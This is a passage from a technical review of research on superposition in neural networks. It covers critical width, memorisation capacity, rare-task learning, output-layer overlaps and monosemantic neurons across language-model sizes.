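The factor in front is 1 for these strengths. Apart from such a factor, this is the width that compressed sensing needs to recover E active features out of n. Guo and colleagues confirmed that the critical width grows with E in trained networks with 10,000 features, but they didn't test how it changes with n. As a sign of this critical width in practice, they cite Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow networks to imitate a language model and found that the loss stopped improving at a floor when the width was below a critical value of this form.

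Well below the critical width, the loss comes mostly from ignored features, so it is proportional to E and hardly depends on the width. Well above that width, the loss comes from crosstalk, so it is proportional to 1/m and grows almost as the square of E. If the number of active features out of 10,000 rises from 50 to 100, the loss doubles in a very narrow network and grows about 3.5-fold in a wide one. Liu and colleagues found the loss roughly proportional to E even under strong superposition, but they tested only between 1 and 7.5 active features, and the formula of Guo and colleagues assumes many active features.

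### An example with 10,000 features, 50 of them active

For n = 10,000 and E = 50, the formula gives a critical width of 50 × ln 200, or 265. The trained networks showed full representation at widths of 350 and above. The formula is only a rough guide here because its derivation assumes small crosstalk, whereas at a width of 265 crosstalk is typically 0.5, half the average strength of an active feature. The factor in front of the logarithm is also unreliable. Under the formula, more variable strengths should raise the critical width, but in trained networks they lowered it. Guo and colleagues got a closer match by minimising their approximate loss numerically.

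Once the network stores all 10,000 features, the number of features per dimension is 10,000 divided by the width. The other figures in the table follow from the Welch bound, which the trained networks nearly reached.

| Width | Features per dimension | Average overlap | Mean square of crosstalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 29 | 0.0028 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 20 | 0.0019 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0009 | 0.06 |
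| 2,000 | 5 | 0.0004 | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | 2.5 | 0.00015 | 0.01 |

Guo and colleagues found that the number of features per dimension rises with width below the transition, peaks around it and then falls. Two researchers could therefore each compare a narrow and a wide network trained on the same data and reach opposite conclusions about superposition, depending on which side of the transition their networks were on.

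Crosstalk follows the same path. If the network stores r features, all equally frequent, the mean square of the crosstalk is about

(4/3) × (E/n) × (r/m − 1)

so it rises and falls with features per dimension, r/m. The average overlap stays close to 1/m and falls as the width grows. The number of unrepresented features falls too, and reaches zero at the transition.

Below the transition, the formula of Guo and colleagues is consistent with the result of Elhage and colleagues that features per dimension doesn't depend on width. It gives a constant ratio of 1/(p ln(1/p)), or 38 in this example, where p is the frequency of each feature. But this holds only in a limit where ln(n/E) is very large, which Guo and colleagues say experiments can't reach. For networks of trainable size, the rise in features per dimension that they measured is the better guide.

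Besides spreading the vectors out, training made large positive crosstalk rarer than large negative crosstalk in wide networks, as Guo and colleagues found by comparing trained vectors with random ones. This lowers the loss, because only positive crosstalk can get past the threshold and make an absent feature seem present. The difference disappears when the width is very small compared with the number of features.

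### Uneven and correlated features

In real text, some features are far more common than others. To imitate this, Guo and colleagues made the frequency of the ith feature proportional to 1/i^ε. With ε = 0.2, the most frequent of 10,000 features is about five times as common as the average one. The networks stored the common features first and the rarest last, so the critical width for full representation rose with ε. But the loss fell, because the common features occupied a larger share of the space and received less crosstalk.

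The split between stored and ignored features remained clear only up to an ε of about 1. At ε = 2, the lengths of the vectors varied smoothly from common features to rare ones, and the change to full representation did not happen at any single width. Liu and colleagues counted tokens in four text collections and found exponents close to 1. If features are distributed like tokens, language is near the edge of the range in which the transition is sharp. A language model might then be past the transition for its common features but not for its rare ones.

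The number of active features can also vary from one input to the next. In networks with an average of 20 active features, Guo and colleagues found that more variation raised both the critical width and the loss under full representation. A model that handles both short, simple passages and dense technical ones may therefore need more width than a model with the same average number of active features but less variation.

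Features in these tests still occurred in random combinations, whereas real ones tend to occur together, like "about law" and "formal style". Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on such groups. When there was enough room, the networks made features that occur together nearly perpendicular and let features from different groups overlap. Crosstalk is then lower than one would expect from the average overlap, because the features that overlap most are seldom active at the same time. When room ran short, the networks placed the correlated features side by side, and eventually merged them into a single direction that represented their sum. A merged pair is hard to count because the network represents only what the two features have in common.

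### If the number of features grows with the width

All these experiments compare networks of different widths on the same list of features. A wider language model may have a larger number of useful features, with more of them active at once. The toy results still show what would follow in each case.

Below the transition, the number of features per dimension depends mainly on how rare the features are. If the added features are as common as the existing ones, the network just leaves more features unstored, but if they are rarer, it can store more per dimension. The model of Scherlis and colleagues gives a similar result, because rarer features have higher kurtosis and can share dimensions over a wider range of importance.

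Above the transition, the network stores every feature, so the ratio of features to dimensions rises if the total number of features grows faster than the width. By the formula, the critical width increases only with the logarithm of n if E stays the same. With 50 active features, it is 265 for 10,000 total features and 840 for a billion. It increases almost in proportion to E, so an increase in active features is much more likely than an increase in total features to push a network back into partial representation.

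The next table shows the effect of doubling a network's width from 1,000 under different assumptions about the features. The figures come from Guo and colleagues' formulas for equally frequent features, and those in the last row are especially rough.

| Width | Features | Active | Critical width | Features per dimension | Unrepresented features | Mean square of crosstalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
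| 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 265 | 10 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 265 | 5 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 2,000 | 40,000 | 50 | 330 | 20 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 2,000 | 40,000 | 100 | 600 | 20 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 40,000 | 800 | 3,100 | 13 | 14,000 | 0.31 |

With up to 100 active features, the wider network stores every feature, with no more crosstalk than the original network. With 800 active features, it still stores more features per dimension than the original, but it leaves out over a third of all features, and its crosstalk is five times as high.

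The results of Liu and colleagues suggest the same for strong superposition. Since the minimum overlap hardly depends on the number of features n, the loss should keep falling as 1/m even if n grows. Growth in the number of active features E would offset this decrease. In the range they tested, the loss is proportional to E, so doubling both E and the width m would leave it unchanged. Under weak superposition, new features would add their frequencies to the loss until the network was wide enough to store them.

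Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also found a limit to the m³ gain from superposition that cubed readings allow when rare features are plentiful. They proved that for strengths with a bell-shaped distribution, the reduction in loss can't exceed some fixed multiple of m. If each feature occurs in one input in a million, then, ignoring constant factors, the reduction grows as m³ up to a width of about 100 and at most in proportion to m from a width of about 1,000. So even with an unlimited supply of features, the pressure toward superposition can't keep growing as m³ unless the new features are ever rarer.

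### Features that the network has to find

The toy models can't show which of these cases resembles a language model, because that depends on how n and E change with width, and the researchers chose both numbers. Guo and colleagues suggest using the measured loss of language models to estimate the number of features in text, but they haven't done so yet.

The toy models also receive each feature as a separate number in the input, so they only have to compress the features and restore them. A language model has to compute a feature such as "about law" from the words before it can store it, and computing a feature takes many more parameters than storing it. A wide model could be far above the critical width for storage and still lack features because it can't compute them. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, and these networks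 also used superposition when the features were sparse. However, absolute value is a simple operation, and the features were already present in the input.

Data is also unlimited in these experiments, so they reveal little about overtraining. Guo and colleagues drew new random inputs at every step. In the example with 50 active features, each feature appears about 50 times in every batch and 1.5 million times over the run. Extending the runs from 30,000 steps to 50,000 changed nothing. Liu and colleagues didn't study how the loss depends on the amount of data or the number of training steps. They expect that under strong superposition it depends on how the angles between features change during training, which their theory doesn't yet describe. Many facts appear only a handful of times in a language model's training, so the features it stores depend on how long it trains as well as on how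 much room it has.

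## Controlled training experiments on data volume, rare tasks and training time

Researchers have also kept network size fixed and varied the amount of data, the frequency of particular tasks or the length of training.

### Storing examples instead of features

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on a limited number of examples, T. Each of the 10,000 features was present with a probability of one in a thousand, so a typical example contained about ten. The network had a width of 2, and they trained it on the same T examples at each of 50,000 steps.

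When T was small, the activations for the T training examples pointed in evenly spaced directions, like the corners of a regular polygon, while the directions of the 10,000 features formed no visible pattern. This happened because the network was storing whole examples in superposition. Examples are well suited to superposition because only one occurs at a time, so the network never has to separate two of them. With unlimited numerical precision, it could memorise any number of examples in two dimensions if they shared no features.

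With about 5,000 or more examples, the network stored features instead. It arranged five of them in a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. Between these two regimes, neither the features nor the examples formed a clean pattern, and the loss on new inputs rose before it fell, a pattern called double descent. Double descent also appeared in wider networks, where adding width increased this loss for some dataset sizes.

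Two outside researchers, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn, replicated the main results, though Jermyn's networks needed about 20,000 examples before they stored features. Jermyn found that this threshold changed with the frequency of the features but not with the weight decay. Networks learned features once the dataset contained each one roughly ten times, though this rule fit less well at larger widths. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, the network stored that example alongside four features, in the place where the fifth feature would have been.

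Whether more data increased superposition here depends on whether a stored example counts as a feature. If it does, the number of features per dimension fell from more than a hundred, with several hundred examples around the circle, to 2.5 with plentiful data. If only features that help with new inputs count, more data raised the total number of features from none to five.

### How much a language model can memorise

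Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a similar change in language models by measuring how many bits the models memorised. They first trained small GPT-style models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. The number of bits a model has memorised of a sequence is 704 minus the number needed to encode it using the model's predictions.

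As the dataset grew, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters could hold about 25 million bits, or 36,000 sequences. Doubling the parameters' precision from 16 to 32 bits raised this limit only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues then used real text, and subtracted whatever a reference model trained on much more text could also predict. This left information about the particular training examples. The loss on new text was highest when the dataset was about as large as the model's capacity. With larger datasets, the loss fell quickly and the model held less information about each example. They suggest that a model that can't memorise examples individually has to save space by sharing information between them. They didn't examine the activations, so they don't show that the memorised text was in superposition.

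Capacity doesn't fully determine when a model starts to generalise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number. The smaller models learned the general rule straight away, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorise the training set. Song and Ye's explanation is that small models could learn the rule faster than they could memorise the answers. In their runs, the time needed to memorise random answers grew exponentially with the share of the model's capacity that the answers would fill.

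Current language models train on far more data than they could memorise. A memorisation capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter comes to 0.18 bits per token at 20 tokens per parameter, and 0.002 at 2,000. Overtraining therefore doesn't move a model from storing examples to storing features, because that change happens at much smaller datasets. Passages that recur many times may be an exception, as Jermyn's repeated example suggests.

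### How often a fact has to appear

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity using data that resembles facts more than random sequences do. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography contained about 48 bits of information, in details such as birth date, university and employer. They trained models of up to half a billion parameters on these biographies and estimated how many bits each model had learned.

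In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 1,000 appearances, the shape of the network made little difference. A dense model stored only 1.3 times as much as a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts and the same total number of parameters, though the mixture-of-experts model used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li expect that training beyond 1,000 appearances may add no further capacity.

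This fits Adler and Shavit's limit on computed features, which also depends on the number of parameters, regardless of architecture. However, the number of facts a model stores doesn't determine how many features it has. A model could store a million birthdays with a million features or with combinations of far fewer.

These runs trained the models only on biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk text for every useful one, the amount of useful knowledge stored after 100 appearances fell 20-fold, to about 0.05 bits per parameter. Longer training recovered most of the loss, with the models storing about 0.77 bits per parameter after 1,000 appearances, 15 times as much. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage also reduced the loss at 100 appearances, from 20-fold to twofold. The models therefore had enough capacity for the knowledge, but the junk had kept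 them from using it.

Longer training helps less when the useful text is even rarer. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) varied the share of biographies in the training text. Below a critical share, which was lower for larger models, models learned almost none of the biographies. Training a 70-million-parameter model for longer, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, barely helped. The number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially with the inverse of the share. In Allen-Zhu and Li's setting, 3,000 appearances would be ample, so learning depends on the rest of the training data as well as on how often each biography appears.

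### Learning features in turn or all together

In these experiments, superposition is at most an explanation for the results. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, instead built it into the network and measured how it affected training speed. In their teacher-student setup, a network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed function (the teacher).

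The inputs have 1,024 features, with one active on average. The frequency of the ith feature is proportional to 1/i^a, and the teacher multiplies that feature's strength by 1/i^b. The student compresses the input into K dimensions by giving each feature a fixed random direction. It then applies a K-by-K matrix, reads the features back along the same directions, and adds a bias and a ReLU. Training adjusts only the matrix and the bias.

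For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained a student with 1,024 dimensions, one per feature. Without overlap, the student learns each feature separately, at a rate proportional to its frequency. By time t it has learned roughly the t^(1/a) most common features, and almost all the remaining loss comes from the others. The loss then falls in proportion to 1/t^α, where

α = (a + 2b − 1) / a

With a = 1.1 and b = 0, α is 0.09, so training ten times longer reduces the loss by only 19%.

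With superposition, α was close to 1 for every combination of a and b tested, at widths of 128, 256 and 512, so training ten times longer reduced the loss by about 90%. When the student without superposition had learned about 400 features and not yet started on the rest, the student with superposition was learning all 1,024 together. Each of its dimensions carries a mixture of common and rare features, so an update driven by a common feature also changes how the student handles rare ones.

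The student without superposition also had no bias or ReLU, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of superposition. Chen and colleagues can explain mathematically why mixing makes the student learn features at similar rates, but they found an exponent of 1 only when the bias and ReLU were present, and they don't know why it is 1.

The fast phase ends when width becomes the limit, and the loss of a student with superposition then stays on a plateau however long training continues, even though every input is new. Across widths from 32 to 512, the plateau loss was proportional to 1/width^1.3, so doubling the width lowered it by about 59%. This is slightly steeper than the 1/width that Liu and colleagues found under strong superposition, where a network stores nearly all its features. To get the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, Chen and colleagues had to nearly double the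 width each time compute grew tenfold. Overtraining corresponds to keeping the narrower student and training it until its loss reaches the plateau.

This experiment can't show how training changes superposition, because the researchers fixed it in advance. A student with 128 dimensions has eight features per dimension throughout training, and the overlaps never change. In one variation, Chen and colleagues let training adjust the directions. The exponents stayed between 0.99 and 1.08 and the loss was slightly lower, but they didn't report what happened to the angles between the directions.

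### What a narrow network leaves out

According to Chen and colleagues, a narrow network learns every feature imperfectly. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue instead that it never learns some features, no matter how much data it is trained on.

Their starting point is the standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

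Unlimited data removes the last term but leaves A/N^α, so a smaller model's loss still has a floor. A sufficiently large model can get below that floor with limited data. If both terms follow the formula and the larger model trains at its compute-optimal ratio, it needs about four times as many parameters as the smaller one, using the exponents Huang and colleagues quote. With the exponents in the original Chinchilla paper, it needs about ten times as many. Something in the data must account for the difference between the models, and Huang and colleagues used a toy model to find out what.

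The model learns a mixture of 32 tasks, each of which depends on several features. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by its contribution to that task. Huang and colleagues proved that the best network of width N stores the N features with the highest utility. In one of their settings, the kth task has a frequency proportional to 1/k, and the jth feature of each task contributes in proportion to 1/j². The third feature of the most common task then has the same utility as the first feature of the ninth most common task. A narrow network can therefore store minor features of common tasks while storing none of the features of a rare task.

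Trained networks followed this ranking. Huang and colleagues extended some runs from 100,000 steps to a million, at six widths from 8 to 256. On tasks that a network had not learned by step 100,000, its error stayed near what it would get by always guessing the average, with no sign of slow improvement.

We can learn little about superposition from that result, because the network is linear and the tasks use perpendicular features. Like the toy model of Elhage and colleagues without its ReLU, the network can store only as many features as it has dimensions. Once it has stored the most useful ones, longer training cannot improve it. A nonlinear network might also store some of the rare features that this one leaves out.

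Huang and colleagues also studied how networks with enough capacity learn a rare task. Each training step changes the parameters to reduce the loss on the current batch. Once a wide network has learned the common tasks, they cause only small updates, so what the network learns from a rare example lasts until the next one. A narrow network still makes errors on the common tasks, and the updates that correct them overwrite what it learned from the rare example.

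To test this account, they withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Wide networks retained what they had learned and built on it each time the task returned, while narrow networks learned a little each time and lost it before the next batch. In the simplest case, where a common and a rare task share one neuron, what the neuron has learned about the rare task shrinks exponentially with the length of the gap.

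### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The models were named 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B for their approximate parameter counts, and had widths from 64 to 4,096. The researchers inserted small tasks into the text that could not have appeared elsewhere in it. They picked 100 unrelated words and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In one task, the model had to identify which of two words had the smaller number. In the other, it had to add the two numbers modulo 100 and output the word for the result.

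Half of the 10,000 possible word pairs never appeared in training, so models could not do well on those pairs by memory alone. The larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than the smaller models could. When the comparison task appeared ten or more times per batch of about four million tokens, all the models had learned it about equally well by the time they reached the same general language-modelling loss, so size only changed how quickly they got there. When it appeared once per batch, the smaller models followed the larger ones for a while and then stopped improving, each at a different level.

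Huang and colleagues' small models were extremely overtrained by the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, although they list overtrained models among the cases they didn't test. A run of 210 billion tokens gives the 4B model 45 tokens per parameter, the 20M model about 7,300 and the 4M model about 30,000. The smaller models' learning still stalled, which is fairly direct evidence that overtraining doesn't make up for size when a task is rare.

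The researchers also looked for the features the models used to solve each task. For the comparison task, the models represented the hidden order of the words along a single direction near the first layer. Moving a word's activations along this direction changed the model's answer as expected in 96% of cases. For addition, the features were waves of different frequencies over the numbers from 0 to 99, a known way for networks to do modular arithmetic. Larger models and models that saw the tasks more often represented the order more accurately, contained more of the waves, and did better on the unseen pairs. For these two tasks, at least, larger models had fewer unrepresented features. The experiment doesn't give the total number of features, so it can't show whether larger models had more features per dimension.

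To measure interference, Huang and colleagues inserted 100 comparison examples every 100 batches. For the neurons most involved in the task, they compared the gradient that would best improve performance on the task with the gradient that training followed. The table shows the cosines between the two gradients, with their spread.

| Model | Width | Whole batch, when it contains the task | Ordinary text only |
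|---|---|---|---|
| 20M | 192 | Swings widely | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300M | 1,024 | 0.04 ± 0.04 | Near 0 |
| 1B | 2,048 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.0001 ± 0.02 |

In the 1B model, ordinary text hardly moved the task's neurons in the direction relevant to the task, while batches that contained the task consistently moved them the right way. In the 20M model, ordinary text moved the neurons along that direction by amounts that varied from batch to batch, which masked the effect of the task examples.

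Some of this difference probably comes from geometry alone. A neuron in a wider model has more incoming weights, so its gradient has more coordinates, and random directions with more coordinates are closer to perpendicular. Going from a width of 192 to 2,048 should shrink the cosines between random directions about 3.3-fold if the number of neurons is the same. The measured spread fell from 0.09 to 0.02, a drop of similar size. But chance can't explain the small model's average of 0.10.

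Gradient interference disturbs what a network learns, unlike crosstalk, which disturbs what the network reads on a particular input. The two effects are probably related, since features with overlapping directions pass through many of the same weights, but Huang and colleagues didn't measure the overlap between features. If the two effects are related, packing features closely in a narrow model makes them harder to read and also makes the rare ones harder to learn.

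### Does more data add features, replace them or refine them?

At a fixed width, more data can do all three, and which one dominates depends on how far training has gone. Replacement matters most on small datasets, where features replace memorised examples. Later in training, replacement would require a change in the data mixture. In Huang and colleagues' toy model, a rare feature displaces a common one only if its utility is higher. More text from the same mixture doesn't change the utilities, but switching to a different mixture late in training does.

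More data adds features as long as the model has unused capacity and the new features occur often enough to learn. The biographies give a rough idea of how long this can last. Suppose a fact's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words. Training on 100 times as many tokens then makes 100 times as many facts appear at least 1,000 times. But the knowledge a model can store only doubles, from 1 to 2 bits per parameter, between 100 and 1,000 appearances per fact and then stops growing, so most of the facts that become frequent enough to learn can't fit.

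Published models seem to behave as if they had reached such a limit. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on facts ranging from well known to very obscure. Across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, accuracy at a given size rose by about 1.6 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. If the number of parameters needed to store facts had fallen as quickly as the number needed for reasoning skills, accuracy would have risen by about 15 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that training tokens per active parameter roughly tripled every year over much of the same period. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and developers also changed their training data, perhaps towards text with fewer obscure facts. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that longer training keeps adding knowledge at a steady rate. Li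 also found that total parameters predict the knowledge of mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters do, as Allen-Zhu and Li's results would suggest.

A model without room for more facts can still improve by refining the features it has. Chen and colleagues' student model did this from the start, because all its features were present in superposition before training. A language model has to create its features first, so it probably adds common features early and improves many features together later. Refinement could reduce crosstalk without changing the number of features per dimension, for instance by moving features that often occur together further apart.

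Overtraining most likely raises the number of features per dimension, but more and more slowly as the parameters fill up. As training continues, more features have appeared often enough for the model to learn them but remain unrepresented, and the pressure toward superposition keeps growing. None of these experiments tracked the overlap between features in a language model as its training data grew, so they don't show whether the model packs its features more tightly in response.

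## Trained models of different sizes: output layers, neurons and experts

Developers often release a language model in several sizes trained in much the same way, which lets researchers see what changes as models grow. Nobody has a complete list of the features in any of these models, so researchers have measured things they can list, such as the tokens a model can output and the neurons in its layers, and drawn conclusions about features from those.

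### Tokens in the output layer

A language model's output layer contains one vector for each token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model measures how far its final activations extend along each vector, and the token with the largest value gets the highest probability. OPT, GPT-2 and Pythia, three older families of open models, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions, so the vectors have to overlap.

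Liu and colleagues measured these overlaps in the three families and in Qwen2.5, a newer family from Alibaba. No token's vector had shrunk to zero, and the typical length hardly depended on model size. The average overlap was roughly 1/m, where m is the width, though the measurements were too noisy to fit a line. They concluded that language models are in strong superposition, the regime in which their toy networks stored nearly all features.

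They also compared the models' losses. For models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, they fitted the loss on four text collections with the formula

L = C/m^a + L₀

The best fit, which used the same C and a for every model and a separate L₀ for each combination of model family and text collection, had a = 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, combining the published relationship between loss and parameter count with the one between parameter count and width gave a = 0.88 ± 0.06. Both values are close to the exponent of 1 that crosstalk produced in the toy networks.

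The overlaps are weak evidence for strong superposition. Random vectors also have an average overlap of 1/m, so the randomly initialised output layer of an untrained model would give the same result. The table compares 1/m with the Welch bound, the lowest possible average overlap, for a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens and the widths of four OPT models.

| OPT model | Width | Tokens per dimension | Minimum average overlap | Average overlap of random vectors |
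|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 768 | 65 | 0.00128 | 0.00130 |
| 1.3B | 2,048 | 25 | 0.00047 | 0.00049 |
| 6.7B | 4,096 | 12 | 0.00022 | 0.00024 |
| 66B | 9,216 | 5.5 | 0.00009 | 0.00011 |

Even at the largest width, the two differ by less than a fifth, so a rough 1/m relationship shows only that the vectors are spread out about as well as random ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained overlaps in their toy networks were usually more even than those of random vectors, but they didn't make this comparison for language models.

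Treating tokens as features also means that the number of features per dimension must fall as models in a family get wider, whatever they learn, because the vocabulary size hardly changes. In OPT it falls from 65 to 5.5. That decrease can't show whether larger models represent more features of other kinds, such as authors or legal concepts.

Tokens are also not necessarily separate features. The vector for "cats" could be the sum of a direction for cats, one for animals and one for plurals. A model could build 50,000 such sums from a few thousand perpendicular directions without any superposition. Liu and colleagues expect some structure of this kind, because "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", and training should push the vectors of such tokens towards each other.

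The exponent of the loss is better evidence, because it depends on what the models learned. If crosstalk causes the part of the loss that shrinks with width, doubling the width removes nearly half of that part. But the wider models in these families are also deeper. Liu and colleagues assume that developers keep depth and width roughly in balance, so that the loss from too few layers shrinks about as fast as the loss from too few dimensions. They also mention an earlier theory that gives a loss proportional to 1/m without superposition, because many parts of the network do the same task and their independent errors average out as the network gets wider. That theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need, so it may not be a likely explanation here, but the exponent alone can't rule it out.

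### How many neurons it takes to detect a feature

Other studies have looked at the neurons in the hidden layers. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. For each feature, they trained sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that detect the feature from at most k neurons in one layer, with k ranging from 256 down to 1. If a single neuron is enough, the model has come close to giving the feature its own neuron.

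On average, the larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but the trend depended on the kind of feature. Features for programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew, while those for parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some of the simplest features, such as those for capital letters and spaces, were most concentrated in the smallest models.

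Gurnee and colleagues suggest two processes that would produce this mixture. Larger models can have a dedicated neuron for a feature that smaller models spread over several neurons or don't represent. They can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts. A probe for "all capitals" would then need several neurons in the larger model, even though each has a more specific meaning.

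The clearest sign of superposition came from compound words. Pythia models process "social security" as two tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that responded to the pair but not to either word alone. Each of these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Because those phrases differed from neuron to neuron, the sum of three neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. Two-word phrases are well suited to superposition because only one can end at any given token.

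These neurons were in the early layers, and judging by the models' weights, the first quarter of the layers seems to use much more superposition than the rest. Compound words were about as concentrated in the large models as in the small ones, so a 100-fold increase in parameters doesn't seem to have reduced the sharing of neurons for this kind of feature.

A probe that needs several neurons isn't always a sign of superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. A model could represent "living female footballer" by combining these with a neuron for football, so a probe for that description would need three neurons even though each has a single meaning.

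The search also favours larger models because they have more neurons to choose from. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest has 524,000, so the best neuron for a feature would probably be better in the largest model even if the typical neuron were no more selective.

### Whether monosemantic neurons become rarer

Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, concluded nearly the opposite, that neurons become less monosemantic as models grow. They think this helps larger models perform better, and they propose suppressing monosemantic neurons during training.

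To measure the decline, they picked 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models in the same range of sizes. They scored each activation of a neuron as

(z − z̄)² / S²

where z is the activation, z̄ is the neuron's mean and S² is its variance. They then sorted text into categories, such as nine European languages, and found the category with the highest average score for each neuron. A neuron that responds only to French should have high scores on French text and low scores on everything else. As the models grew, the scores for a neuron's best category became harder to distinguish from its scores for the text as a whole. The trend was the same when they used programming languages or sources of text as the categories.

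These categories are broad, so if larger models split features into narrower ones, their neurons could look less monosemantic when they have only become more specialised. For example, a neuron that responds only to French legal phrases would be inactive on most French text, so it would get a low score for "French" despite having one clear meaning.

The total number of monosemantic neurons could also rise while the average falls. The largest model has 43 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it could have many more monosemantic neurons even if they make up a smaller share.

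Wang and colleagues also point to an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues disabled a French neuron in Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on French text rose by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest. But the largest model has 43 times as many neurons, and other neurons can partly compensate for the disabled one, so each neuron matters less however selective it is.

### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

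Both of these studies depend on features the researchers chose beforehand. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, avoided this by looking for what they call Rosetta neurons, which behave alike in separately trained models. Two models are unlikely to mix the same unrelated features in one neuron, so if a neuron in one model closely matches a neuron in another, both probably respond to something distinct in the data.

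Dravid and colleagues took pairs of models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia and OPT, and ran the same 10 million tokens through both. The families divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers compared activations over stretches of text between token boundaries that both models share. They computed the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other, and counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most highly correlated neuron.

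They repeated this for models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, which have about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. Ten times as many neurons gave three to five times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match fell by half to two thirds. Exponents for vision models were in the same range. The number of matches still grew more slowly than the number of neurons when the researchers required a neuron to match in three families, and when they accepted several close counterparts instead of one.

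A larger model has more neurons to compare, which might produce more matches by chance. Dravid and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first compared untrained networks and found few matches and no steady growth with size. They then shuffled the text positions for one trained model in each pair, so that they were comparing activations on unrelated pieces of text. Each neuron kept the same set of activation values, but only 20 to 100 matches remained, again with no steady growth. The amount of training text doesn't explain the trend either, because the exponent was about 0.68 among Pythia models trained on the same number of tokens.

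The matched neurons, or Rosetta neurons, also became more selective as models grew. Dravid and colleagues measured the similarity between each neuron's output weights and the vector of every token in the output layer. If a neuron promotes a few tokens strongly and most others hardly at all, these similarities have a high kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the largest values are. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average kurtosis of Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while that of the remaining neurons stayed near zero. In Pythia, the kurtosis of the neurons' inputs followed the same pattern.

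For vision models, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. As the models got larger, the share of neurons judged monosemantic rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others. Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that these measures of monosemanticity are rough. The examples that activate a neuron most can be misleading. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that responded to a wide variety of phrases, but in 16 of its top 20 examples it was responding to the same fragment of German words.

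A practical test gave a clearer result for one neuron. Dravid and colleagues picked a Rosetta neuron in a Pythia model that seemed to respond to JavaScript, and used its average activation to rank functions written in six programming languages. They used an F1 score to measure how well the top-ranked functions matched the true JavaScript set. This score is 1 for a perfect match and is lowered by both false detections and missed cases. Ranking by the neuron scored 0.98, as did asking the model to name the language. Another neuron in the same layer, which also seemed to respond to JavaScript but had no match in the other model, scored 0.09. Random selection scored 0.06.

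The Rosetta neurons of larger models were also more specialised, with more of their strongest activations on code and mathematics. In a small Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, about 7% of the neurons had a match in GPT-2. Disabling these Rosetta neurons harmed the model's predictions far more than disabling the same number of other neurons in the same layers.

### Why the number of clean neurons might grow slowly

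Dravid and colleagues explain these results with a budget argument similar to the one Scherlis and colleagues made for toy networks. Each feature r has an isolation score, s, calculated for the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly. The score is the variance in that neuron due to the feature divided by the variance due to everything else. A high score means that the feature accounts for nearly all of the neuron's variance.

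The features are ranked by importance, and the feature at rank r has importance w proportional to 1/r^β, with β above 1. Isolating a feature with score s is worth w × log(1 + s), so each further increase in s adds less than the last. The sum of the isolation scores can't exceed an amount proportional to the number of neurons, N.

As in that earlier argument, the best allocation makes a little more isolation worth the same for every feature that has any. So w/(1 + s) is equal across those features, which gives

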